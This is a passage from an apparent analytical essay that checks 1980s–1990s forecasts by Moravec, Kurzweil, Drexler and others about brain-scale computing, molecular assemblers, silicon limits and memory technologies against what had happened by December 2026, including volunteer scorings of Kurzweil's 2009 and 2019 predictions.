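Moravec's own rating of Deep Blue supports the stricter reading. He put the machine at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else, because its special chips could only process chess moves. The 16-bit speeds similarly come from circuits that do little except multiply tables of numbers, while the 32-bit speed comes from the card's more flexible processors. But modern neural networks spend nearly all their time on this kind of multiplication, and Moravec wanted the hardware for AI. The forecast was therefore met on time for AI but is still open for general-purpose computing.

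Memory fell much further behind. Moravec argued that a machine needs about one megabyte for each MIPS, the ratio computers had always had, and he found the same ratio in the brain. If each of its 100 trillion connections stores one byte, a brain holds 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of that. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 125 million megabytes by 2023, but that much memory would have cost more than $100,000 that year.

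### Kurzweil's 2019 device

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections, each doing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that figure around 2010. China's Tianhe-2 was the first to do so on the standard benchmark, in 2013, about three years late.

The book gives two prices for a brain-scale personal machine in 2019, $4,000 (in 1999 dollars) in the chapter on that year and $1,000 in the timeline at the back. An endnote shows that he calculated the larger figure. In 1997, $2,000 of specialised chips did 2 billion connection calculations a second. Doubling that every year for 22 years gives about 8 million billion in 2019, and spending twice as much gives about 16 million billion, which he treated as close enough to a brain. By the same arithmetic, $1,000 would have bought only a fifth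 of a brain's computing power, so it is fairer to judge his forecast by the $4,000 figure.

With inflation, that came to a little over $6,000 in 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, compares the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations per second, and puts the shortfall at about 1,000 times. The true ratio is about 1,800, but the iMac was a poor choice because it provided much less computing per dollar than graphics cards did. Five Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards cost about $6,000 that year and together did about 70 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and 570 trillion at 16 bits. Kurzweil's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 280 at 32 bits and 35 at 16 bits.

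Kurzweil's forecast would still fall short today. Prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so the budget is now about $8,000, enough for four RTX 5090s at list price. At 4 bits, they perform about 6,700 trillion operations per second, a third of his target. Nvidia advertises twice that speed by assuming that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, but even then the four cards fall short. Both speeds also overstate how close the cards come, because Nvidia counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while each connection calculation needs both.

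Kurzweil's mistake was to assume that computing per dollar would double every twelve months. He called this assumption conservative because he thought the pace might be speeding up. An RTX 5090's list price is about $1,000 in 1997 money, which bought a billion calculations per second in 1997. At 32 bits, computing per dollar therefore doubled about 16.7 times in 28 years, or once every twenty months. Even at 4 bits, it doubled only every sixteen months.

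Sceptics on the Extropians' list, by contrast, underestimated progress. In October 1997 Finney doubted that computers' performance for the price would double even every two years over the next decade, which would have been a 32-fold gain. Intel's popular quad-core chip of 2007 did more than a hundred times as much arithmetic per second as its best desktop chip of 1997, at a lower price.

| Forecast | Mark (operations per second) | Date given | Verdict, December 2026 |
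|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met on time |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ in a $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | Met on time |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in a $1,000 home computer | Before 2030 | Met on time at 16 bits; still open at 32 bits |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Met on time (2005) |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Met on time (2018) |
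| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | Around 2010 | Met late (2013) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ in a $4,000 device | 2019 | Not met |

### Did ability follow the hardware?

Moravec was interested in hardware because he thought the arrival of intelligent machines was "paced by the growth of computing power", as he wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), an online preview. But his adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

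Moravec's main evidence was that AI progressed slowly while the computing power available to its programs stagnated. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. After 1990 that power doubled yearly, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and steer vans along roads. This fits his view, but the 1990s also brought new methods, especially programs that learned from examples, and the timing alone can't separate their effects from those of faster computers. Moravec partly answered this by arguing that learning becomes worthwhile only at around 100 MIPS, when programs have too many settings for a programmer to adjust by hand.

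Later events gave him some support. Researchers had trained neural networks to recognise images since the 1980s, but the breakthrough came in 2012, when a team in Toronto used the same basic method to train a much larger network for about a week on two consumer graphics cards. The hardware and the huge collection of labelled images were new.

But brain-scale hardware did not bring brain-scale ability. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 100 trillion operations per second and reached 260 trillion, yet Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI at the time. Machines first passed for human in a controlled five-minute conversation about twenty years later, and in December 2026 they still could not replace skilled workers across all non-physical jobs. The gap is smaller for the cheap machines that Moravec cared about. Home computers had reached his mark at 16-bit precision by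 2020, and chatbots that could discuss almost anything arrived in 2022.

Moravec expected expensive machines to contribute little, writing that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He had the economics wrong, because a company that can sell millions of copies can afford a very expensive original. He described this kind of copying in the same paper, predicting that big computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, would do the training and that the results would then be copied into huge numbers of cheaper machines. AI companies now spend far more than twenty million dollars on training a single model.

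Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 60 billion operations to produce one token, a word or part of a word. At 30 tokens a second, faster than most people read, that is 1.8 trillion operations per second, under 2% of an RTX 5090's 32-bit speed. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 15,000 of the card's 32,000 megabytes of memory. Larger models would fill the memory long before they used all the computing power, so the size of the model a person can run at home depends mostly on memory, which fell behind Moravec's ratio.

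Training takes much more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A machine running at Moravec's brain figure of 100 trillion operations per second would need about a hundred years to do that, and Blue Gene/L would have needed almost forty. Finishing in a month would require a machine about 1,200 times as fast as the brain figure, which is close to his guess for the factory computers. Outside estimates for training GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Finishing that in three months would require about 25,000 times the brain figure.

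In 2018, the American machine Summit became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁷ operations per second on the standard benchmark, about the speed needed to train GPT-3 in a month. GPT-3 appeared two years later. This sequence does not support Moravec's method of forecasting, because the threshold comes from GPT-3 itself, and nobody in 1998 could have known which training run would matter.

Training a model can also be compared with the computing a brain does by adulthood. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a brain running at Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second would do about 6 × 10²² operations in that time. GPT-3 used about five times as many in training and GPT-4 about 300 times as many, and neither could do everything an adult can. Either the brain does far more computing than Moravec estimated, or it learns far more efficiently than these models do. With Kurzweil's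 higher figure, twenty years comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimates for GPT-4's training. Kurzweil may therefore have estimated the brain's computing power more accurately than Moravec, even though he got the date for the hardware wrong.

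## Did molecular machines and nanoelectronics arrive?

The home computers that reached Moravec's brain estimate ran on silicon chips. Eric Drexler and his circle had expected machines that build with single molecules, and computers made from the parts those machines produced, to be taking over by then. By December 2026 nobody had built either. Nanoelectronics did arrive, because silicon parts kept shrinking, to a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) in places. Several forecasters in the 1990s had thought this shrinking was about to end.

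### Assemblers and rod logic

Drexler describes an assembler at work in a passage of *Engines of Creation* that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. A tape carries the instructions, conveyors bring in molecules, and an arm presses each one into place, where it bonds on contact. Drexler expected the arm to be very fast because it would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm. For comparison, he noted that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second.

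By 1993 Drexler and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, were designing such an arm on a computer. It would contain about four million atoms, according to Platt's *Wired* article *Nanotech* (1993). At a million atoms a second, one arm would need more than a billion years to put together a gram of carbon. The scheme therefore depends on doubling, since an arm could make another in about four seconds and the copies could make more copies. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gives a figure of under three hours to assemble a one-kilogram object, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the subject around 2015. That would take about five million billion devices working at once.

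The computers would have used moving parts instead of electricity. In Drexler's "rod logic", sliding rods one molecule thick carry stops that block or release one another, as in a mechanical calculator. He thought a rod-logic computer slightly larger than a virus would match a personal computer of 1993. *Nanosystems* gives a figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. The RTX 5090 graphics card does about 2 × 10¹¹ 32-bit operations per second per watt, about 50,000 times fewer.

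### Why these communities tied it to AI

Drexler was counting on automated design software, and AI researchers could use the enormous computing power expected from molecular machines. The Foresight Institute still treats advanced nanotechnology and AGI as the two central technologies of the future. Marvin Minsky was one of its advisers, and Drexler introduced Minsky's talk on computing with molecular manufacturing, published as Minsky (1995), *Virtual Molecular Reality*. Yudkowsky thought AI was more important than nanotechnology. In 1996 he wrote to tell a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* that the material wealth it would bring mattered far less than the increase in intelligence it would lead to.

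Chatbots arrived in 2022 on ordinary silicon, even though the assembler was late. If each technology would quickly bring the other, AI should have been late too. John Clark, who still posts to the Extropians' list, wrote in May 2026 that he had wondered for years which would come first and had learned "about four years ago" that it was AI (Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*).

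AI has begun to help develop molecular technology. Drexler's first paper on molecular machines, in 1981, proposed starting with designed proteins, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to researchers who used computers to design proteins and predict their shapes. Adrien (2026) reports in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a microscope for more than 25 hours, moving molecules one at a time to build a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance.

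### The dates

It is hard to say what Drexler first predicted. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) says *Engines of Creation* forecast assemblers in thirty years, which would mean 2016. But a Foresight Institute essay from about 2018 says people were generally reluctant to give dates in the early years, and calls a 1994 remark by Drexler roughly the clearest statement of the first decade. Drexler said that people hoping for the benefits of nanotechnology should conservatively plan on waiting twenty years, and that people worried a competitor would get there first should conservatively plan on ten. Those are safety margins for planning, so they can't be scored as a forecast, though both periods have passed.

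Drexler's 1993 forecast in *Wired*, preserved in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, is easier to check. He wrote that around 2015 devices would shrink to the size of molecules, the energy needed to switch them would fall to the scale of molecular vibrations, and "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". The fastest supercomputer of June 1993 did about 60 billion operations per second, so a million of them would do 6 × 10¹⁶. A leading phone of 2015 did roughly 200 billion, which fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 300,000. The best phones of 2026 do about two trillion and still fall short by a factor of about 30,000. Switching energy was also far higher than he forecast, with a logic gate in a 2015 chip using tens of thousands of times the energy of a molecular vibration at room temperature.

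In August 1995, *Wired* asked five researchers to predict when five events would happen, among them the first molecular assembler and the first nanocomputer. The researchers included Robert Birge, a chemist who worked on computer memory made from proteins; Donald Brenner, a materials scientist; J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who ran the main internet discussion group on nanotechnology; and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize the following year.

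| Panellist | Assembler | Verdict, December 2026 | Nanocomputer | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birge | 2005 | Not met | 2040 | Still open |
| Brenner | 2025 | Not met | 2040 | Still open |
| Drexler | 2015 | Not met | 2017 | Not met |
| Hall | 2010 | Not met | 2010 | Not met |
| Smalley | 2000 | Not met | 2100 | Still open |
| Average | 2011 | Not met | 2041 | Still open |

Without Smalley's forecast of 2100, the average date for the nanocomputer would be about 2027. Drexler and Hall put the assembler and the nanocomputer within two years of each other, presumably because they expected the assembler to build the computer. Smalley put them a century apart. He also gave the earliest date for the assembler, although he later became its best-known opponent. He may have had a much simpler device in mind.

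The verdicts depend on Drexler's definition of a nanocomputer as a computer with molecule-sized working parts. If a few parts several nanometres wide were enough, any recent phone would count.

Merkle told Platt in 1993 that real results were possible in maybe twenty years, if people made the right decisions. In 2005, Kurzweil wrote that advanced nanotechnology would most likely appear in 2025, but it did not. He also expected manufacturing based on it to be in widespread use by the late 2020s, which could still happen, but only if someone builds an assembler almost immediately. Drexler's longer planning period, Merkle's estimate and Kurzweil's date were all twenty years away when they gave them. Foresight has published an essay on whether the technology always appears to be about twenty years off, and Hal Finney made the same complaint about the Singularity.

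In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson explained why sound physics had produced such poor dates. Drexler worked out what physical law permits, and Hanson accepted many of the results, but he pointed out that this method gives little indication of how fast anyone will build the technology. He guessed that the 27 years since Drexler's first book had brought 10–30% of the necessary progress. At a steady pace, the rest would take until somewhere between the 2070s and the 2250s.

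### Building with atoms in 2026

The closest anyone has come is a series of experiments at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund. Merkle and Robert Freitas, another veteran of Drexler's circle, are co-authors. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that their involvement connects the work to more than two decades of theory about how to place carbon atoms by machine.

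*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Ottawa team put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. The team reversed this arrangement by scattering tall molecules over a surface and hanging a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule stands on three legs and holds a pair of carbon atoms at the top, under a protective iodine atom. The molecules both image the chip and supply the carbon for building on it.

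The team first strips two hydrogen atoms from the chip to expose a reactive site. It then uses a voltage to knock the iodine off one molecule, away from the site, leaving the molecule's carbon pair ready to react. With the voltage off, the team lowers the chip toward the molecule in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the team pulls the chip back, the carbon breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip.

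This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also extended a pair into a four-carbon chain. Building two such chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the full sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or eighteen atoms.

Drexler and Merkle's arm needed four million atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take two million steps. At a 93% success rate per step, a run of 100 steps would finish without an error about once in 1,400 tries. A real machine could correct some mistakes, but it would still need to be thousands of times more reliable. The work also took place in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each tool molecule delivers only one pair of atoms, and nothing in the apparatus can copy itself. The experiments do show that a machine can use mechanical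 force to make a chosen bond at a chosen place, which is the elementary step Drexler needed, but no one has built the assembler.

Other methods are much faster but do less. MIT News (2026) reported that a team from MIT, Oak Ridge and other institutions used an electron beam to move tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes at room temperature. The beam rearranges atoms inside an existing solid, whereas an assembler has to build new objects from supplied parts.

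### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley objected to that elementary step when Pescovitz interviewed him for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1997), after Smalley had spoken at a Foresight conference. He said that a robot placing single atoms would need fingers smaller than the atoms, but the fingers would be too fat because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky to let go. The deeper difficulty was that the atoms around the new one also move. He estimated that 10 or 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction, each able to move in three directions, which leaves up to 60 motions to control.

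At that point Smalley still thought the idea could work if the finger had a catalyst or enzyme at its end, saying "then I think you can do it". He hardened his position in *Scientific American* in 2001, and in 2003 he and Drexler exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler answered that assemblers would have no fingers of the kind Smalley described. They would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) bring molecules together. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or diamond. Drexler said his machines would work without water and did not depend on enzymes, but Smalley thought this left out the chemistry.

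The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which supported Drexler, maintained that Smalley took his stance because he feared for government research money after the computer scientist Bill Joy published an alarming article about nanotechnology in April 2000. Concern about funding may have sharpened Smalley's tone, but he had made the finger arguments more than two years before Joy's article.

Scientific bodies did not settle whether Drexler's molecular machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in his calculations, but the Academy did not think they could predict what such machines would achieve. The Royal Society in London had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that the machines were possible. The debate was also confused because "nanotechnology" meant both ordinary research on very small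 materials and Drexler's molecular factories. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) traced this confusion to the scientists themselves.

The Ottawa experiments bear directly on the finger arguments. The tool does let go of its carbon, and Clark took the experiments as proof that the sceptics were wrong. But the researchers succeeded by doing much of what Smalley had asked for. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports using the same tool on bare silicon, where nothing restrained the neighbouring atoms. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Covering the surrounding surface with hydrogen kept most of the neighbours from reacting. Changing the tool mattered as much. When the chemists replaced its germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed a silicon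 atom in all 163 attempts. Chemists have to design each tool for a particular reaction.

So Smalley was wrong if he meant that no mechanical device could place atoms and release them, but he was right that the chemistry at the tip would be the hard part. His other objection from 1997 remains unanswered. He pointed out that the promise of endless abundance assumes assemblers about a thousandth of a millimetre across, so that billions fit in a coffee cup. If each one took up a cubic centimetre and placed one atom at a time, making anything would take years. The Ottawa apparatus is far larger than a cubic centimetre.

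Drexler has moved some way from the picture that Smalley attacked. By the time of the Open Philanthropy review he called building "atom by atom" an inaccurate popularisation, disclaimed any universal assembler and favoured starting with biological materials such as proteins and DNA. He blamed slow progress on a lack of agreement about feasibility and methods, while Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, blamed the difficulty of the science. The Ottawa work favours Jones's explanation, since a funded team that agreed on its method and needed 47 authors for one paper had reached eighteen atoms. Cosma Shalizi, a former believer, makes a similar point in his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (2026). He writes that even people whom Drexler inspired ended up with technology that was "wet, stochastic and dirty", and he doubts that this was because they were too stupid or conservative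 to follow the original plan.

### The wall that silicon was supposed to hit

Many people in computing also expected silicon to need a successor soon. In December 1996 *Byte* magazine printed predictions from eight prominent figures, and Sullivan (1996), in *MEDIA*, passed on the answers about nanotechnology to the Extropians' list. Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, said chips would "run out of gas in 10 years" and that engineers would eventually arrange individual molecules. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Netscape, expected chips based on quantum dots and tunnelling, which exploit the way electrons behave in tiny spaces, to begin arriving by about 2007. He expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to last through 2020, after which molecular nanotechnology would bring a sudden jump.

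In October 1997, Finney predicted on the list that there would be "a big wall in computer technology" within ten years. He argued that voltages could not keep falling as parts shrank, so the electric fields inside chips would become too strong, and he saw no practical replacement for silicon. Yudkowsky dismissed this, listing copper circuits, qubits, quantum transistors, scanning tunnelling microscopes, nanotechnology, diamond disk drives, parallel processing and networked computing.

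Finney was right about voltage. It stopped falling much in the mid-2000s, at around one volt, and clock speeds, which had climbed for decades, levelled off at a few gigahertz. But chip components kept shrinking. The three items on Yudkowsky's list that did most to keep computers improving were copper wiring (which replaced aluminium from 1998), several processors on each chip, and data centres linking many thousands of chips. All three are ways to get more out of silicon. Qubits exist, but quantum computers do not do the work of ordinary chips, and nothing else on the list had a comparable effect.

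Engineers kept improving silicon chips by changing the transistor's shape. A transistor is a switch whose gate turns the current through a channel on or off. When the channel is flat and very short, current leaks beneath the gate even when the switch is off. In 2012 Intel began selling chips whose channels stood up as thin fins, with the gate wrapped over three sides. In the newest design, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Samsung introduced it in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. Researchers are also changing the materials around the silicon. Jain (2026), in *A Carbon Layer Just 0.8 Nanometers Thick Could Help Chips Keep Shrinking*, reported on an insulating carbon film that also stops copper from seeping out of the wiring.

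The names of these chips exaggerate how small their parts are. Until the 1990s, a name such as "350 nanometre" roughly matched a real dimension, usually the length of the gate. Shrinking every length to 0.7 times its size halves a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5), so each generation's name was about 0.7 times the last. Manufacturers kept to this sequence (10, 7, 5, 3) after they had begun to increase density in other ways, such as taller fins and tighter layouts. On a "3 nanometre" chip, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart and the closest wires more than 20. The name means only that the chip is a generation denser than a "5 nanometre" one. Judging Drexler's 2015 forecast by these names makes it look much more accurate than it was.

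The gains were still huge. Mark Voelker, a graduate student who had built a microscope with two tips, told Platt in 1993 that molecular electronics should fit a million transistors into the space of one and run them a thousand times faster. Compared with Intel's first Pentium, sold that year, silicon chips now have roughly 20,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre and run about 75 times faster. That is a combined gain of about 1.5 million times, compared with the billionfold gain Voelker hoped for. Carbon nanotubes, the most discussed replacement for silicon, are far behind. In 2019 an MIT team built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, while a phone chip that year had over eight billion silicon ones.

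| Forecast | Event | Date given | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart, 1996 | Chips "run out of gas" | 2006 | Not met |
| Andreessen, 1996 | Quantum-dot and tunnelling chips begin to arrive | About 2007 | Not met |
| Andreessen, 1996 | Moore's Law lasts | Through 2020 | Met on time |
| Andreessen, 1996 | Molecular nanotechnology brings a sudden jump | 2020 | Not met |
| Finney, 1997 | Silicon hits a wall | 2007 | Not met |

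Andreessen's forecast succeeded, judging by transistor counts. Intel's Pentium Pro had 5.5 million transistors in 1995 and Apple's M1 had 16 billion in 2020, so the count doubled every 26 months on average.

### Memristor memory in three years

Drexler expected memory to be an early use of molecular devices, perhaps as chips holding a terabyte (a million megabytes) of working memory. By 2019, storage cards the size of a fingernail held a terabyte, but they used flash, the silicon memory in phones and cameras. The largest working-memory chips hold only a few thousand megabytes.

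Hewlett-Packard's memristor also failed to displace flash memory. A memristor is a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it keeps its state when the power is off. The engineer Leon Chua proposed it on theoretical grounds in 1971. In 2008 a Hewlett-Packard team led by Stanley Williams announced that it had made one from a film of titanium dioxide a few nanometres thick. In April 2010 Williams said the company could have a rival to flash in three years, storing 20 gigabytes per square centimetre. That August, Hewlett-Packard signed up Hynix, a large South Korean memory maker, to manufacture it.

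The date moved back repeatedly. In 2014 Hewlett-Packard announced The Machine, a new kind of computer to be built around memristors. The following year it said the first version would use ordinary memory chips, and the prototype it showed in 2017 did. Hewlett-Packard never sold memristor memory, so the forecast was not met. It could be read more loosely, since Williams argued that all memories that work by switching resistance are memristors. Panasonic began selling a small control chip with some memory of that kind in 2013, on schedule, but the chip did not compete with flash.

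Samsung started stacking flash memory cells in layers in 2013, the year memristors were due, and the best flash chips now store around 200 gigabytes per square centimetre, ten times Williams's target. He had based that target on the density he expected flash to reach by 2013, but flash kept improving after that.

Phase-change memory got further. It stores data by using heat to switch a material between a glassy and a crystalline state, which differ in electrical resistance. Gordon Moore, of Moore's Law, co-wrote an article about an early version in 1970. Micron sold it for cheap phones from 2012 but stopped within two years. In 2015, Intel and Micron announced a much faster memory, which outside analysts identified as phase-change, and Intel sold it under the name Optane from 2017. It worked well, but it cost more than flash and was slower than main memory, and too few customers needed something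 in between. Micron left the business in 2021. Intel closed its own in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory. Phase-change memory survives mainly inside control chips for cars.

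## How did Kurzweil's lists for 2009 and 2019 score?

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains enough forecasts to calculate a success rate, unlike the few forecasts of assemblers, molecular computers and new kinds of memory. Its chapters on 2009 and 2019, both written in the present tense, contain more than 200 statements about chips, schools, warfare, medicine and the arts. Kurzweil gave himself a success rate of 86% to 94% for 2009. Outside volunteers gave him 30% to 42% for the same chapter and 24% for 2019.

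### Four counts of one chapter

Kurzweil first counted his results in January 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 more were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, printed the full tally in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). By October Kurzweil had divided the chapter into 147 predictions, and *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) gives his verdict on each, with reasons.

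Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, first judged ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He found five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and he could not classify the last. To avoid relying on a single judge, he split the chapter into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on two internet forums. Eighteen people signed up and nine finished. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so they could not choose which ones to judge. They rated each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide".

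The nine volunteers made 531 judgements, about three per statement. One of them rated all 172 and another rated only ten, but Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, found that giving each person equal weight hardly changed the result. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, added 204 judgements of statements they chose themselves.

| Judge | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly | Partial or undecided |
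|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% |

The two groups of volunteers also differ by twelve points, which shows how much the score depends on the judge. One possible cause is their instructions, which Armstrong printed in a companion post on his method. He told his own volunteers to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, but the Youtopia group did not get that rule. Some of them may have marked a sentence false only because the one before it was false.

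### Why the counts differ

The score depends on how the text is split into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Read as one forecast, this was wrong. Armstrong's list treats it as two statements, one false and one true, and the true one required no foresight. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because one wrong assumption may make four or five dependent statements false.

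But splitting explains only a small part of the gap. If Armstrong's 172 statements are roughly a finer division of Kurzweil's 147, each of the 115 predictions that Kurzweil called entirely correct should contain at least one true statement. If the volunteers had agreed with him, they would have found at least 115 of the 172 statements true, or 67%, but they found only 42% true. The rest of the gap comes from how people interpreted the wording.

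Kurzweil interpreted some of his predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct, citing music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he called this essentially correct, partly because each core of a modern processor could count as a separate computer. He read other predictions literally. When critics objected that hardly anyone owned a display that projected images onto the eye, he answered that he had never said such displays would be common.

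Armstrong, by contrast, told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt. They were to ask what a 1999 reader would have understood by a word like "routinely", and whether someone who believed the statement then could have profited from it. But he let them count anything that had come true as late as the end of 2011, and told them not to mark a statement down for being trivial.

Kurzweil could fairly object that volunteers from internet forums might not know the latest products, but that matters for only a few items. Most of the disputes were over how to interpret the predictions, not over facts. Kurzweil wrote that no "translating telephones" were on sale as of June 2009 and that apps appeared later that year, so the dispute was over whether a few months of apps made the technology "commonly used". He also said that three-dimensional chips were in common use, but there the evidence supported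 his critics. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up only about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015.

### One statement, two verdicts

Two careful people disagreed about whether Kurzweil's prediction "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" had come true. One of Armstrong's volunteers listed it among the statements that had, and thought it almost too obvious to count. Another reader of the results objected that laptops have keyboards and still outsold tablets.

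The forecast can be judged false because a portable computer in 1999 meant a laptop, and someone who had acted on the forecast by building laptops without keyboards would have lost money. It can also be judged true, because Kurzweil's surrounding passage describes small devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions. Those are smartphones, and most phones sold in 2009 had a number pad or a touchscreen instead of a full keyboard. An investor who had backed pocket computers in 1999 and held on would have done very well.

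Kurzweil's own defence is weaker. He also counted music players, cameras and game consoles, although few of them made calls or gave directions. If every gadget with a chip is a portable computer, then most portable computers already lacked keyboards in 1999, when people carried pagers, pocket calculators and Game Boys, so he predicted nothing new. Rennie made the same objection to Kurzweil's 2005 claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010. He pointed out that if smartphones and tablets count as the disappearance, it had already happened by 2005.

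A rating of "true" is therefore defensible for phones on the narrow reading. But a scorer who chooses that reading has to use the passage's context everywhere, including where it lowers the score, and Kurzweil did not.

### The list for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in the spring of 2020 with more people. He divided the 2019 chapter into 105 statements, and 34 of the 46 volunteers returned 3,078 judgements in total, with 24 of them rating every statement. This time there was no grace period, and the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020) required statements to be true in 2019 itself. Volunteers were also told to ignore the effects of the pandemic, which had just moved offices and classrooms online.

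According to Slashdot's report of Armstrong's results, 12% of the judgements were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". The missing grace period can't explain much of the drop from 2009, since little on the list came true in 2020 or 2021 except because of the pandemic.

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. Only five statements got the same rating from every volunteer who rated them, and that rating was always "false". He had written that ordinary phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and that people could be fooled about whether someone else was physically in the room. He also expected a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. People would use it for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it to the real thing even with a human partner nearby. All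 five predictions failed because of one wrong assumption about touch and displays, so they are closer to one miss than to five separate ones.

Kurzweil's predictions about medicine and materials also did badly. He expected life expectancy to exceed one hundred by 2019. Future and Cosmos compares this with American life expectancy of 78.9 years, which had been falling. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotubes to have replaced silicon by then.

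The best-scoring statement, with an average mark of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next, at 1.4, was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. That was insightful for 1999, before smartphones or social networks. Some software forecasts, such as better speech recognition and machine translation, also held up well. One reader who had graded the earlier list and skimmed this one thought that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software.

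The volunteers agreed with one another only moderately. They disagreed most about the prediction that computers would be so widespread that a student's lack of one would rarely be an issue. Whether that came true depends on which students a person has in mind.

### A stricter count

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu scored Kurzweil separately and got 7%. He was checking a claim by Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had been right. Diamandis had cited Wikipedia's list of the predictions, so Luu used that list as it stood at the time and judged each entry as written. If an entry joined two claims with "and", both had to be true, and near misses counted as wrong. After Luu excluded entries that were too vague to judge, 59 remained, with target dates from 1985 to 2019, and four of them were right. Including a few borderline entries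 would make it seven of 62.

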